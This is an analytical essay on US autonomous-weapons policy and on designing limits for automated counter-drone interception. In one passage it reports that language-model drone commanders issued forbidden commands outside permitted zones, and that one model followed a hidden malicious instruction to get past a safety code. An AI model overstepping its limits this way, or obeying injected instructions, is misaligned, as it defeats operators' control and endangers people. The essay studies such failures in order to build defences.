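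Groups are harder to authorise in advance because they change. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, seen 20 minutes earlier, which has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, or who would answer for an unlawful strike if they did. Air defence has a similar problem on a shorter timescale. An operator approves eight tracks, the group splits up behind a hill, and the radar picks up nine objects on the far side. A sensible reading is that the approval continues to cover only the tracks the system has followed without a break. The ninth object was never in the approved group, and if nobody can tell which one it is, all nine need a fresh decision.

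### The exemption for saturation attacks

Autonomous weapons normally need a special review by senior officials, on top of the ordinary process for buying and testing weapons. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the system. Before the system enters operational use, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

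The Department of Defense waives this review for some uses. The exemption closest to the subject here has five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The system is operator-supervised, as defined above.
2. It selects and engages materiel targets, meaning equipment rather than people.
3. It does so for local defence.
4. Its purpose is to intercept an attempted attack that is time-critical or saturating.
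5. It protects either an installation with personnel, as a static defence, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with personnel on board.

The fourth condition is looser than the argument from lack of time. The directive does not define "time-critical" or "saturation", and an attack need only be one or the other, so a single fast missile can qualify. Nobody has to calculate how many approvals would fit in the time available. The condition still sets some limit. If a commander leaves the automatic mode on while single slow drones arrive half an hour apart, that use may fall outside the exemption, because the attack is neither saturating nor obviously time-critical. Commanders of the regional and functional commands must make sure that forces do not use a system outside the exempt categories without specific approval. The exemption therefore depends on how a system is being used, and the same gun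 can be exempt at one point in a night and need approval at another.

The exemption removes one review and leaves most of the directive in force. Developers still have to test the hardware and software realistically against opponents who adapt, however the system is acquired. The military departments still have to arrange a legal review of its purchase or modification, certify that operators have been trained, and design the weapon so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Acquisition guidance must also call for the decision that a system is exempt to be documented before development and again before fielding.

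The exemption from senior review means that no senior official has to verify that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to "non-targets". That is the most relevant check for a gun that may be used where helicopters fly. The general duties on testing and law cover much of the same ground, but they leave the check to the organisation that wants the weapon.

Those remaining duties take time, and the Pentagon's leadership wants less delay. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth identified lengthy safety reviews as one cause of delays in counter-drone equipment and told reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The memo concerned bases and other sites in the United States, where unauthorised drones have become common. According to Vincent (2026),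 in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, a corrected version of 5 November told officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The same article reports that completed legal reviews still go to the department's General Counsel, through the task force's legal adviser. The reviews therefore remain, but a reviewer who has doubts about a system now has to weigh them against having the delay reported.

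### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already contained an exemption for supervised defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, in terms that closely fit Phalanx and Patriot. The current directive, issued in 2023, is wider in some places and more exact in others.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the weapon | Static defence of manned installations, or on board the manned platform it protects | May also be elsewhere, connected by a network |
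| Permitted targets | Anything except people | Materiel |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt if an operator supervises |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link | Must not go on to choose new targets | No equivalent clause |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | Defined, excluding types and classes |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and geographic area |

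Commentators mostly treated the revision as a clarification. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of it, told reporters it was "not a major policy change". Kahn (2023) took much the same view in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically but saw that as a fault, because it considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

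For drone defence, the changes are larger than those verdicts suggest. Networked defence lets a launcher on one hill protect a base behind another, as modern drone defences do. The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is broader still, because it does not require the attack to be time-critical or saturating, or the defence to be local. The missing clause about lost links probably matters less than it seems. A weapon intended to choose new targets after losing contact would count as autonomous anyway, and it would hardly count as supervised if its operator could no longer intervene.

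In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. The 2012 directive expressly said that the legal review could not be waived. The Department of Defense also removed that exception in 2023, but another part of the directive separately requires legal reviews, and the waiver does not apply to that part. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for the 2026 fiscal year also requires that Congress be notified of any waiver.

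### Hard cases

An unstaffed power station fails the fifth condition because it is an installation without personnel. Oddly, a supervised gun protecting an empty patrol boat on deployment is exempt from the senior review, while the same gun at an unstaffed site that powers a hospital is not. A commander might argue that guards who visit the site satisfy the condition, since the directive sets no minimum number of people or hours. Counting the gun's own crew would go too far, because any weapon with a crew beside it would then satisfy the condition wherever it stood. The condition presumably exists because protecting human lives justifies a faster procedure. On that view, the people who depend on the electricity ought to be taken into account, but the directive does not provide for them.

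A whole city is a poor fit for different reasons. It is populated, but it is hardly an "installation", and it is hard to call the defence of an area 30 km across "local". The directive defines neither term. A commander could instead list the barracks, the air base and the headquarters inside the city and set up a supervised defence for each. That would be closer to the text, provided the defended areas really were separate. If twenty of them overlap until they cover every street, the commander has in effect authorised fire over the whole city, where helicopters and light aircraft fly, and should seek the review required for that.

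Distance alone does not exclude a forward interceptor from the exemption, because networked defence does not require the weapon to be beside the installation it protects. But the whole exemption is still limited to local defence. If a drone is 10 km from an air base and flying straight at it, there is little doubt about what the interceptor is defending. At 150 km, the same drone could turn towards any of a dozen places, some of them perhaps unstaffed. An interceptor that patrols a border and attacks whatever crosses it is defending a region, which is not local defence of an installation.

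The directive permits more against crewed aircraft than a reader would expect. It takes its meaning of "materiel" from the Pentagon's general dictionary, where the term covers military equipment broadly and so includes an enemy bomber with a crew aboard. The 2012 wording ruled out selecting humans as targets, but it had the same gap, because the target selected is the bomber, even though the missile also kills its crew. This reading also fits the older systems, which navies and armies built to shoot down aircraft as well as missiles. A force that wants its drone defence never to fire on a crewed aircraft without individual approval therefore has to write that restriction into the envelope itself.

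Approving "any drone of this model" is the clearest case of not selecting a specific target group, because a model is a type of target and the definition of such a group explicitly excludes types. An operator who approves every Geran-4 that appears tonight has not selected a group, so the system is autonomous regardless of how its interface labels the approval. It may still be exempt if it is supervised and defends a staffed base against a raid.

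A weapon that falls outside the exemption can still be legal and comply with policy. The Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The defence of the unstaffed power station needs more signatures, and the officials who sign will have to consider the risk to other aircraft. A state at war has so many energy sites to defend that one approval for a well-described type of defence would be more practical than one for each site. The directive allows this because it requires no new review when an earlier approval already covers the system and its intended use.

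### The update that is overdue

These distinctions may not last. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. By law, the defence committees in Congress must be told of any change within 30 days, so they could know of a revision before the public does.

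The order gives little indication of what the new text should contain. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorously tested AI that is reliable, robust and controllable. It does not mention saturation attacks, supervision or the senior review. An official could cite the first aim to argue for a wider exemption, or the second to argue for keeping it narrow. The order also provides for a classified annex, which may be more specific.

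Among outside suggestions, Just Security calls for a more precise account of what makes a target group specific, while the CSIS proposal on targeting software, mentioned earlier, would put the tool that proposes targets under the same rules as the gun. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops, and questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules on autonomous weapons.

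A few small changes would settle most of the hard cases in pre-authorised interception. The Pentagon could define "local", decide whether essential civilian sites count as installations with personnel, and treat crewed aircraft separately from drones. Dropping the supervision requirement would be a much bigger change, because it would allow a gun to operate when nobody can stop it and no senior official has examined its design.

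### Britain and France

Other governments rely on broader principles. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy wordings in use among Australia's coalition partners, including the American phrase about appropriate human judgement. Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted another in a 2022 policy paper, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement may be real-time supervision or setting the system's operating limits beforehand. British policy accepts pre-authorisation as a form of human control more openly than the American directive does. It has no counterpart to the five conditions, so a British commander defending an unstaffed power station would not face the American difficulty, but would have less guidance on how narrow the limits should be.

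In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could set or change their own mission without human command. It accepted partially autonomous ones, on condition that commanders fix limits for each mission, including the targets, the area and the duration. A system that fires by itself at drones over a closed stretch of coast for four hours could meet that condition. If its software could extend the four hours because the raid was still going on, it would be changing what the commander had authorised.

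## Choosing the limits of the envelope

Under the French condition, commanders still have to choose the limits. If a limit is too wide, the system may fire at a helicopter, and if it is too narrow, some attack drones fall outside it. Operators can still approve shots at those drones one at a time, but if there are many, requests for approval queue up as before and some drones get through. Commanders therefore have to weigh the drones each limit would let through against the mistakes it would prevent.

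### What the target is and how it flies

The limit on target class, for example "fixed-wing one-way attack drones", comes closest to what a commander has in mind. It excludes helicopters, airliners and flocks of birds. Software has to infer the class from an object's size, movement and perhaps a camera image, so a narrow class may miss a new model of drone until someone updates the software. The class also doesn't show whose side a drone is on. The US Army's counter-drone manual, *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), warns that friendly and enemy forces may fly the same type.

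A class can also be too wide for the threat actually present. In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and the board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The system analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove. Checking all four did not prevent the error, because the limits for each were so wide that a jet descending to land fell within them.

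Bounds on speed and height exclude airliners at cruising altitude and most birds, but they also exclude drones that fly faster or higher than expected. Safronov (2026), in *1020th Brigade's Jet Drone Shoots Down Geran-5 at 430 km/h*, reports on a Russian jet drone that would have fallen outside the 150–250 km/h bound in the coastal example above. A commander might widen the bound to 600 km/h to cover both propeller and jet drones, but that would let in nearly every light aircraft and helicopter, and many airliners on approach. Two separate bands, one for each kind of drone, would let in fewer of these aircraft but would miss a drone that flies at a speed between them.

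A bound on direction of approach protects aircraft that are leaving or passing by, but it also stops the system from intercepting drones that circle round and arrive from behind. Russian planners keep changing routes and could easily send drones that way. The bound also depends on the radar measuring direction correctly. In January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after take-off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said that the launcher was misaligned by 105 degrees. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) concluded that this would have made an airliner coming from the airport, to the south-east, appear to come from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. A direction bound would probably have allowed the crew to fire.

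### Where, when and with what

An area limit keeps automatic fire out of places where the commander cannot be sure what traffic is present. An army commander who controls the ground around a base may not control the airspace above it, and must then agree the area with whoever does. If the area is small, drones can fly around it, and there is little time to intercept those that cross it. At 450 km/h, a drone crosses a zone 5 km deep in 40 seconds.

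The time window limits how long the system can act on outdated assumptions. If air traffic controllers close a stretch of airspace at midnight and reopen it at four, an envelope still open at five is based on a closure that has ended. But with short windows, the system misses drones that arrive just after one expires. Raids often last for hours, so someone also has to renew the window while dealing with the raid.

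A commander can also restrict which effectors may fire automatically. Shells that miss can cause damage where they land, and jamming may disrupt friendly equipment or, according to *ATP 3-01.81*, make a drone crash and cause damage. A pilot may be able to turn an interceptor drone away, but if the automatic mode covers only interceptor drones, the defence loses the speed of automatic gunfire in the last few kilometres.

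A limit on the number of shots stops one mistake from turning into several. The Iranian crew fired at Flight 752 twice, thirty seconds apart. Iran attributed the crash to the first missile, so a limit of one shot per track would not have saved the passengers. A limit on total shots, or a compulsory pause after each one, addresses errors that affect several tracks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* (2025) reports that in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy Super Hornet and fired at another about a minute later. A pause might have prevented the second shot, but during a real saturation attack it would let drones through.

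The envelope needs a separate limit on where debris may fall, because a correct shot at a real attack drone can still drop burning wreckage on a block of flats. When this limit prevents a shot, the drone flies on. In November 2026 Polish commanders held fire on a Russian drone out of concern for civilians, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Drone Enters NATO Airspace*, and it went back to Ukraine. Holding fire did Poland no harm, but the decision would have been much harder if the drone had been heading for a Polish power station. Software can apply the limit only if it can predict where the pieces will land, which depends on wind, height and how the drone breaks up.

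### Whom to protect and how far to trust the sensors

One limit should rule out interception of protected aircraft and in protected air corridors, even when an aircraft meets all the other limits. Military aircraft identify themselves through identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ground station sends a coded signal and the aircraft's transponder replies. NATO's airspace control doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*, makes Mode 5, the newest encrypted version of IFF, the standard for entering a theatre of operations, but a medical helicopter or a cheap interceptor drone may not carry it. The defence may also be unable to read civilian transponders. Experts consulted by the Government of Canada said that Russian-made systems like the one that hit Flight 752 may send their signals on a different radio band from the one civilian transponders use.

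A corridor requires no equipment on the aircraft, as long as the pilot and the battery have the same map. The Tornado followed the published speed and height for its return, but the Ministry of Defence found that it might have taken a different route if the procedures had allowed for the position of the Patriots. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, recommended safe return corridors after reviewing Patriot's performance in Iraq. An attacker who discovers a corridor can fly along it, and operators would have to approve each shot there.

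The required certainty is the minimum confidence, say 98%, that the classifier must report before the system may intercept. This threshold excludes borderline cases, but also real drones that the sensors see poorly, for instance in rain or at long range. It protects less against misidentification in unfamiliar conditions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, warns that an algorithm trained in one environment can be confidently wrong in another, with no sign of the error. A commander should therefore ask how often the classifier was right at that confidence, with the same sensors, in similar terrain and weather.

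Sensor health is easy to overlook because every other bound relies on it. The check tests whether the radar is aligned, the IFF equipment works and the clocks agree. Nine airliners left Tehran before Flight 752 that night, and comparing their known routes with the tracks on the launcher's screen should have revealed the 105-degree alignment error, if it was already present. But a faulty health test blocks every automatic shot at once, possibly in the middle of a raid.

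### Every bound, and no benefit of the doubt

With n bounds, the rule for combining them is:

engagement of track x at time t is allowed only if b₁(x, t) = met, b₂(x, t) = met, …, bₙ(x, t) = met

Each b is one bound, and its value is "met", "not met" or "unknown". An unknown value is treated as "not met". For example, if the envelope requires a camera image and cloud blocks the camera's view, the system is not permitted to fire. A measurement with a margin of error meets a bound only if the whole range of possible values falls within it. A height of 900 metres, give or take 200, therefore fails a ceiling of 1,000 metres, because the true height could be as much as 1,100 metres.

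The Gettysburg case shows why this should be the default. According to The Washington Times (2025), the crew members on watch did not know that their IFF system had failed, and the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. People decided to fire, but software that treated "unknown" as "not friendly" would also have fired, and sooner.

"Not a friend" is hard to write into the rule because no attack drone will signal that it is hostile. If a missing IFF reply is enough to meet the bound, any aircraft with a broken transponder becomes a target, as the Tornado did. But if a missing reply counts as unknown, the system never fires. A workable bound instead requires that the defence know where all friendly aircraft in the area are and that the track not be one of them.

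With each added bound, the rule excludes more real attack drones from pre-authorised interception. Suppose there are eleven bounds, each wrongly excludes 2% of attack drones, and these errors are independent. About 80% of attack drones would then meet all eleven bounds (0.98¹¹), and in a raid of 40, about eight would need individual approval. Four operators could handle at most eight in the earlier example of drones detected 10 km away at 450 km/h, and only if the display immediately showed them which drones needed approval.

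It is worse when a value is missing for every track. An attacker who jams the only radar that measures height can stop all automatic fire, and then 32 of the 40 drones arrive before anyone has time to approve a shot. This is a serious objection to the default, but letting the system guess would also be dangerous, because the system is most likely to confuse a friend with an attacker while the radar is jammed. It would be better to have a second sensor that can supply the missing value, or to prepare in advance a smaller envelope that does not need it.

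American policy for bases at home, by contrast, avoids detailed limits. The Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet on a policy signed in December 2025, says that the department deliberately left out "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" to show trust in commanders and give them flexibility. That is a reasonable way to instruct people, who can notice that a drone belongs to a lost hobbyist. But a commander with this freedom who wanted to use an automatic mode would still have to choose a speed, an area and an end time.

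### When to switch it on

An activation condition must be true before anyone may switch the envelope on. It applies to the whole situation, while a bound applies to one proposed shot. Activation conditions can prevent more mistakes than a better classifier because they can reduce the number of harmless objects the classifier has to judge, and the number of false alarms depends on that number.

The example classifier wrongly calls 0.5% of harmless tracks hostile. In a quiet week, 2,000 harmless tracks pass the base. During a raid, when the airspace is closed, three harmless tracks pass. The last column is for a classifier with an error rate of 0.05%.

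| When the envelope is open | Harmless tracks | False alarms at 0.5% | False alarms at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout a quiet week | 2,000 | 10 | 1 |
| During one raid | 3 | 0.015 | 0.0015 |
| During seven raids | 21 | 0.105 | 0.0105 |

If the envelope is open only during raids, the ordinary classifier produces about one false alarm in ten weeks, even with a raid every night, while the better classifier produces one a week if left on through quiet weeks. A hostile label is also much more likely to be correct during a raid. If the ordinary classifier recognises 38 of 40 attack drones in a raid, only about one hostile label in 2,500 is wrong. If a single stray drone turns up in the quiet week and the same classifier recognises it, ten of the eleven hostile labels are wrong.

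In 2003, Patriot batteries faced conditions similar to the quiet week. Over 30 days they engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 sorties for each missile. The Defense Science Board noted that with some 60 batteries monitoring the airspace, there may have been millions of chances for a mistake, so even a very rare failure was likely to occur. It described the largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, as suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to that war, and recommended more operator control. An activation condition would complement that advice by reserving the automatic mode for the heavy attacks that justify it.

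The figure of three harmless tracks is an assumption, and the commander has to keep the actual number that low. Civilian traffic may disappear during a raid, but friendly military aircraft take off. The Gettysburg fired at friendly jets after a Houthi drone and missile attack. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, after an Iranian attack with drones and missiles. Kuwaiti air defences had shot down three American F-15Es in March. Friendly interceptor drones are also a problem because they resemble the attackers. If 30 of them are flying and the classifier mislabels 10%, a single raid produces three false alarms, 200 times the figure in the table.

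A condition such as "a raid is in progress" also needs evidence from outside the classifier, such as a warning from a national air defence centre or a separate radar. Otherwise a software fault that labels a flock of geese as twenty drones would both switch the envelope on and supply the targets. The first drones of a raid may arrive before anyone has confirmed it, and operators have to deal with those individually.

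### When two checks fail together

A second bound, such as one on speed and route, can cut false alarms further. If only one false alarm in 50 also passes this bound, the ten false alarms in the quiet week fall to 10 × 1/50 = 0.2 a week, or one every five such weeks.

The multiplication is correct only if one in 50 is the share of the classifier's false alarms that pass the speed-and-route bound. The share of all harmless traffic that passes is easier to observe, but it can be much lower. Suppose 40 of 2,000 harmless tracks pass the bound. A classifier that itself uses speed and route will tend to mislabel those same 40. If eight of its ten weekly false alarms come from that group, the bound leaves eight false alarms a week, forty times the calculated 0.2.

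A small shared cause is enough to spoil the result. Let c be the share of false alarms that come from a fault which defeats both checks, and let one in 50 of the rest pass the second bound by chance. The share that passes both is then

c + (1 − c) / 50

With c at 10%, this is 11.8%, so 1.18 false alarms a week remain, almost six times as many as with independent checks. A stricter second bound would remove few of them, because most come from the shared fault.

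In the Tornado case, the shared cause was missing communications equipment. It was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew could not see the wider air picture. The Ministry of Defence thought that the missing equipment may also have contributed to the battery's difficulty in obtaining the codes for Mode 1, a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. One late shipment may therefore have caused two seemingly separate safeguards to fail. The jet's own Mode 4 transponder had an unrelated fault. On the Gettysburg, the data link was unreliable, the ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. TWZ reports that the IFF fault was a software problem that affected other ships as well. Asking a neighbouring ship might therefore not have provided an independent check.

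Flight 752 shows how bounds that look separate can depend on the same alignment. The launcher's misalignment would have falsified every value measured relative to north, including direction, area and corridor. Experts told the Government of Canada that it should not have affected the aircraft's apparent speed or the fact that it was climbing. Five geographical bounds that rely on one alignment therefore provide only one check against this kind of error. A requirement that the target be level or descending would have been a second check, though it would also exclude a drone that climbs before its final dive. Commanders can test for such dependence by listing the sensor, software, data link and power supply that each bound needs, and looking for any that appear more than once.

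### Carey's map

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposes a more general way to set limits in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). The idea combines two decisions:

1. Before use, an authority certifies each autonomous system and gives it a rating for each kind of task, which expresses how much confidence it deserves there.
2. The commander divides the operating area into cells, classifies the risk in each, and sets the highest level of autonomy allowed there for a limited time.

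In a cell without civilians or friendly forces, a system with a suitable rating may engage a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only a system with a higher rating may do so, and others need direct human control. The map and the time windows are loaded before launch. When the system crosses a boundary or a window expires, it drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new designation. It can do this without a radio link, which matters because Carey is thinking mainly of drones that fly into jamming. Inertial navigation drifts without outside signals, so a system whose position is too uncertain for a cell should not be certified to act autonomously there.

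Carey argues that choosing a mode for each weapon, as on an Aegis ship, is not enough for fast drones, because one flight may pass over a village, a friendly platoon and empty ground, and no single setting suits all three. Parts of the scheme resemble the no-fire areas and the zones that open and close at set times that armies already use. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone that chose and bombed its own target relied on a human-drawn map.

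Carey concedes that the hard part is classifying the cells correctly and updating them as the fighting shifts. A certified rating does not guarantee safety, and the trade-off between risk to civilians and military effect remains. He expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome maps drafted by machines, but he wants people to keep making the decision. Human control of that decision also matters for his view of responsibility.

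In air defence, an interceptor may take off in one cell, hit a drone in a second and drop the wreckage in a third, so the limits of the strictest cell should apply. The cells also need to be defined by height, because a helicopter may be flying over an empty field. The scheme is most useful for setting limits on area, time and debris. It helps little with identifying the target, because a certified rating is an average over many tests and a commander needs to know about the particular aircraft present.

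### An envelope for a fictional airbase

Halvik is an invented airbase on a north-facing coast. It has a radar that detects drones at 25 km, an infrared camera, a gun and a stock of interceptor drones that steer themselves. A town lies to the south. The base commander signs an envelope for one night, and the duty officer may open it only if four activation conditions hold:

1. The national warning centre reports at least ten drones heading for this part of the coast.
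2. Air traffic control has closed the airspace and confirmed that no crewed aircraft is within 30 km, except in the western corridor.
3. All sensors have passed their checks within the last hour.
4. A trained supervisor is at the console with a working stop control.

| Bound | Setting |
|---|---|
| Target class | Fixed-wing one-way attack drones, propeller or jet |
| Speed and height | 150–220 or 350–600 km/h, at 50–2,500 m |
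| Direction of approach | Towards the base, on an unbroken track that began over the sea at least 15 km out |
| Area | A sector over the sea, 4–12 km north of the runway |
| Time window | 20 minutes per opening, between 23:00 and 05:00 |
| Effector | Interceptor drones only; the gun needs individual approval |
| Number of shots | Two per track, 24 per opening |
| Protected aircraft and corridors | No shots within 2 km of the western corridor, or at any track that could be a known friendly aircraft or interceptor |
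| Debris | Predicted fall zone entirely over closed water |
| Required certainty | At least 98% from both radar and camera, for three seconds |
| Sensor health | Alignment within one degree of a fixed beacon; IFF, clocks and camera working |

If a medical helicopter is carrying a patient from an island when the warning comes, and air traffic control knows about it, the second condition fails and the envelope stays inactive until the helicopter has landed or entered the corridor. From 20 km away at 210 km/h, landing takes nearly six minutes, in which a propeller drone covers about 18 km. Until then, each interception needs individual approval.

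The dangerous case is an unreported helicopter carrying a patient, with a broken transponder. It comes in from the sea at 300 metres and 210 km/h and meets the bounds on speed, height, direction, area, time and debris. The protected-aircraft bound doesn't exclude it, because the base has no record of the flight. Only the bounds on target class and certainty could still prevent an interception, and both depend on the same radar and camera. In cloud, the camera provides no value, so the system is not allowed to fire at the helicopter or at any real drone. On a clear night, the patient's life depends on at least one of the two sensors recognising a helicopter. A human pilot might also shoot it down. Militarnyi's *Russian Mi-8 Lost on October 1 After Being Shot Down* (2026) reports that a Russian fighter shot down a Russian helicopter. Lowering the top of the slow speed band to 200 km/h would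 exclude this flight and still admit a drone flying at 185 km/h. However, a tailwind of 20 km/h would put that drone above the limit too, because radar measures speed over the ground.

A friendly interceptor drone has missed its target and is returning to base at 400 km/h. It is small, has fixed wings and flies at the same height as the attackers, so the classifier may well misclassify it as an attacker. While its radio link works, it reports its position and the protected-aircraft bound blocks the shot. If the link fails and the radar briefly loses the track, a new track appears 8 km out, heading for the runway. The direction bound rejects this track because it began less than 15 km away. The same bound would also reject a real attacker whose track had broken at that distance, and such breaks are likely to be frequent in a dense raid.

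An interceptor that stops reporting its position could be anywhere within 3.3 km of its last known position after 30 seconds, and anywhere within 13 km after two minutes. The system may not fire at any track that could be the interceptor, so one lost link could soon prevent it from firing anywhere in the sector. To keep the envelope usable, Halvik needs interceptors that come down in the sea within 30 seconds of losing contact, although the base will lose a few aircraft that way.

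A decoy flies from the same direction and at the same speed as an attack drone, so it meets every bound. Shooting it down is within the limits and harms nobody, but uses up an interceptor. If two-fifths of the raid are decoys, as in December 2025, and each track takes one shot, about ten of the 24 interceptors go to decoys. It is safer to rank probable decoys last, so that they receive interceptors only when no likelier attacker is waiting, than to demand more certainty that a drone carries a warhead. With the stricter test, the system would ignore real attackers that resemble decoys, and Russia could make more of them look that way. After the 24th shot the envelope closes, and the duty officer has to decide whether to use the remaining stock on whatever is still in the air.

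## Enforcing the limits while the system runs

The envelope check is the software or hardware that enforces the limits in Halvik's table. It tests every proposed engagement against every limit and blocks the engagement if it breaks any of them. It has to do this within a fraction of a second, many times in a raid, and it matters most when the target-selection software has made a mistake.

### Why the check is a separate part

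The part that proposes an engagement usually relies on a learned classifier, a program trained on examples to label what the sensors detect. Nobody can test such a program on every input it might receive. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible forms, more than 10³⁰, and a real camera image has vastly more. The rule that combines Halvik's eleven bounds has only 3¹¹ = 177,147 possible inputs, because each bound is met, not met or unknown. A computer can try them all almost instantly and confirm that the rule permits a shot when every bound is met and in no other case. The code that checks a measured height against its bound has more varied inputs, but engineers can read it line by line and test it on either side of each limit.

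Aviation engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance, in which a simple, verifiable monitor checks a complex function that people cannot verify. It goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes it as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove how neural networks behave. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) says the monitor needs stronger evidence of reliability than the function it monitors. It also notes that many monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned. If a force uses a second neural network as its envelope check, nobody can exhaustively test either network.

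Some rules do not suit an automatic check. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), which is about software agents, sets four conditions for using one: the event must be observable beforehand, the rule must be definite enough to apply, users must be able to tolerate the interruption, and a later review must come too late to help. A height ceiling meets all four, but a ban on disproportionate harm to civilians is not definite enough, so a commander has to turn it into limits on area, debris and effectors before the envelope opens.

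The best flight evidence for a separate check comes from a modified F-16, the X-62A VISTA. According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine learning had long been prohibited in flight partly because of a "lack of independent control". Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter between the pilot and the flight controls. It leaves the pilot's commands unchanged in normal flight and gradually mixes in a safe manoeuvre as the aircraft approaches a limit on altitude, area or g-force. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the jet within its limits, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. But these limits applied to the jet's own flight, and its instruments measure its height and speed. An envelope check has to judge someone else's aircraft from a distance, and it cannot intervene gradually because a missile is either fired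 or not.

Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, tested a separate check on drones flown by language models, which they treat as untrusted commanders. In 110 simulated trials that tempted a model to leave a permitted zone, the models declined 48 times and issued a forbidden command 62 times. A server outside their control blocked all 62 commands. Another safeguard, which required the model to return a one-time code before the server cut the motors, failed when a model following a malicious instruction hidden in its input returned the code. The simulated motors stopped without any person having seen the request. A drone defence would have the same weakness if the classifier could confirm its own proposals. Ramos Silva and Burke also flew real, unarmed quadcopters in netted cages. Their tests exposed errors in the safety layer itself, including a ceiling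 check that could have hidden a breach of the boundary, so even a short set of rules needs thorough testing.

### Where the check has to sit

A correct check is useless if other software can ignore its verdict. Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, showed this in a simulated counter-drone defence. Two quadcopters and a ground vehicle guard a stretch of coast against one small intruder. The software works in stages:

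1. Radar and radio sensors must both report a drone within three seconds of each other, which creates a candidate target.
2. A camera must confirm the candidate within another three seconds, which makes it a confirmed threat.
3. A supervisor must authorise a response to that threat.
4. The nearest quadcopter flies to the intruder and follows it, while the ground vehicle observes.

Each vehicle also has a safety board that shares no data with this chain. The board uses the vehicle's own sensors to check distance from obstacles, tilt and battery, and it can block any command.

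In one experiment, the team tampered with a quadcopter's steering program so that it flew the aircraft towards a building. When the steering program itself was supposed to apply the board's veto, it failed to do so and the quadcopter hit the building in all ten runs. The quadcopter stopped about six metres short in all ten runs when a separate gate between the program and the autopilot enforced the veto, with the same board and rules. Ten runs without a collision are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28%, at 95% confidence.

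In a weapon, the envelope check should sit on the only path by which a firing command can reach the launcher, so that it can block the command rather than just send "not allowed" back to the targeting software. BAE Systems' *Why military autonomy should think like a brain, not a black box* (2026) describes a layer for autonomous military systems that checks every action against rules of engagement, human authorisation and geographic limits before the system carries it out. The company gives no test results.

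The simulation includes no weapons, and the board prevents crashes rather than attacks on the wrong aircraft. The board ran on the same computer as the software it was restraining. Borghoff and colleagues intend the real board to be a physically separate circuit, but they have not yet tested one.

### When the inputs are wrong

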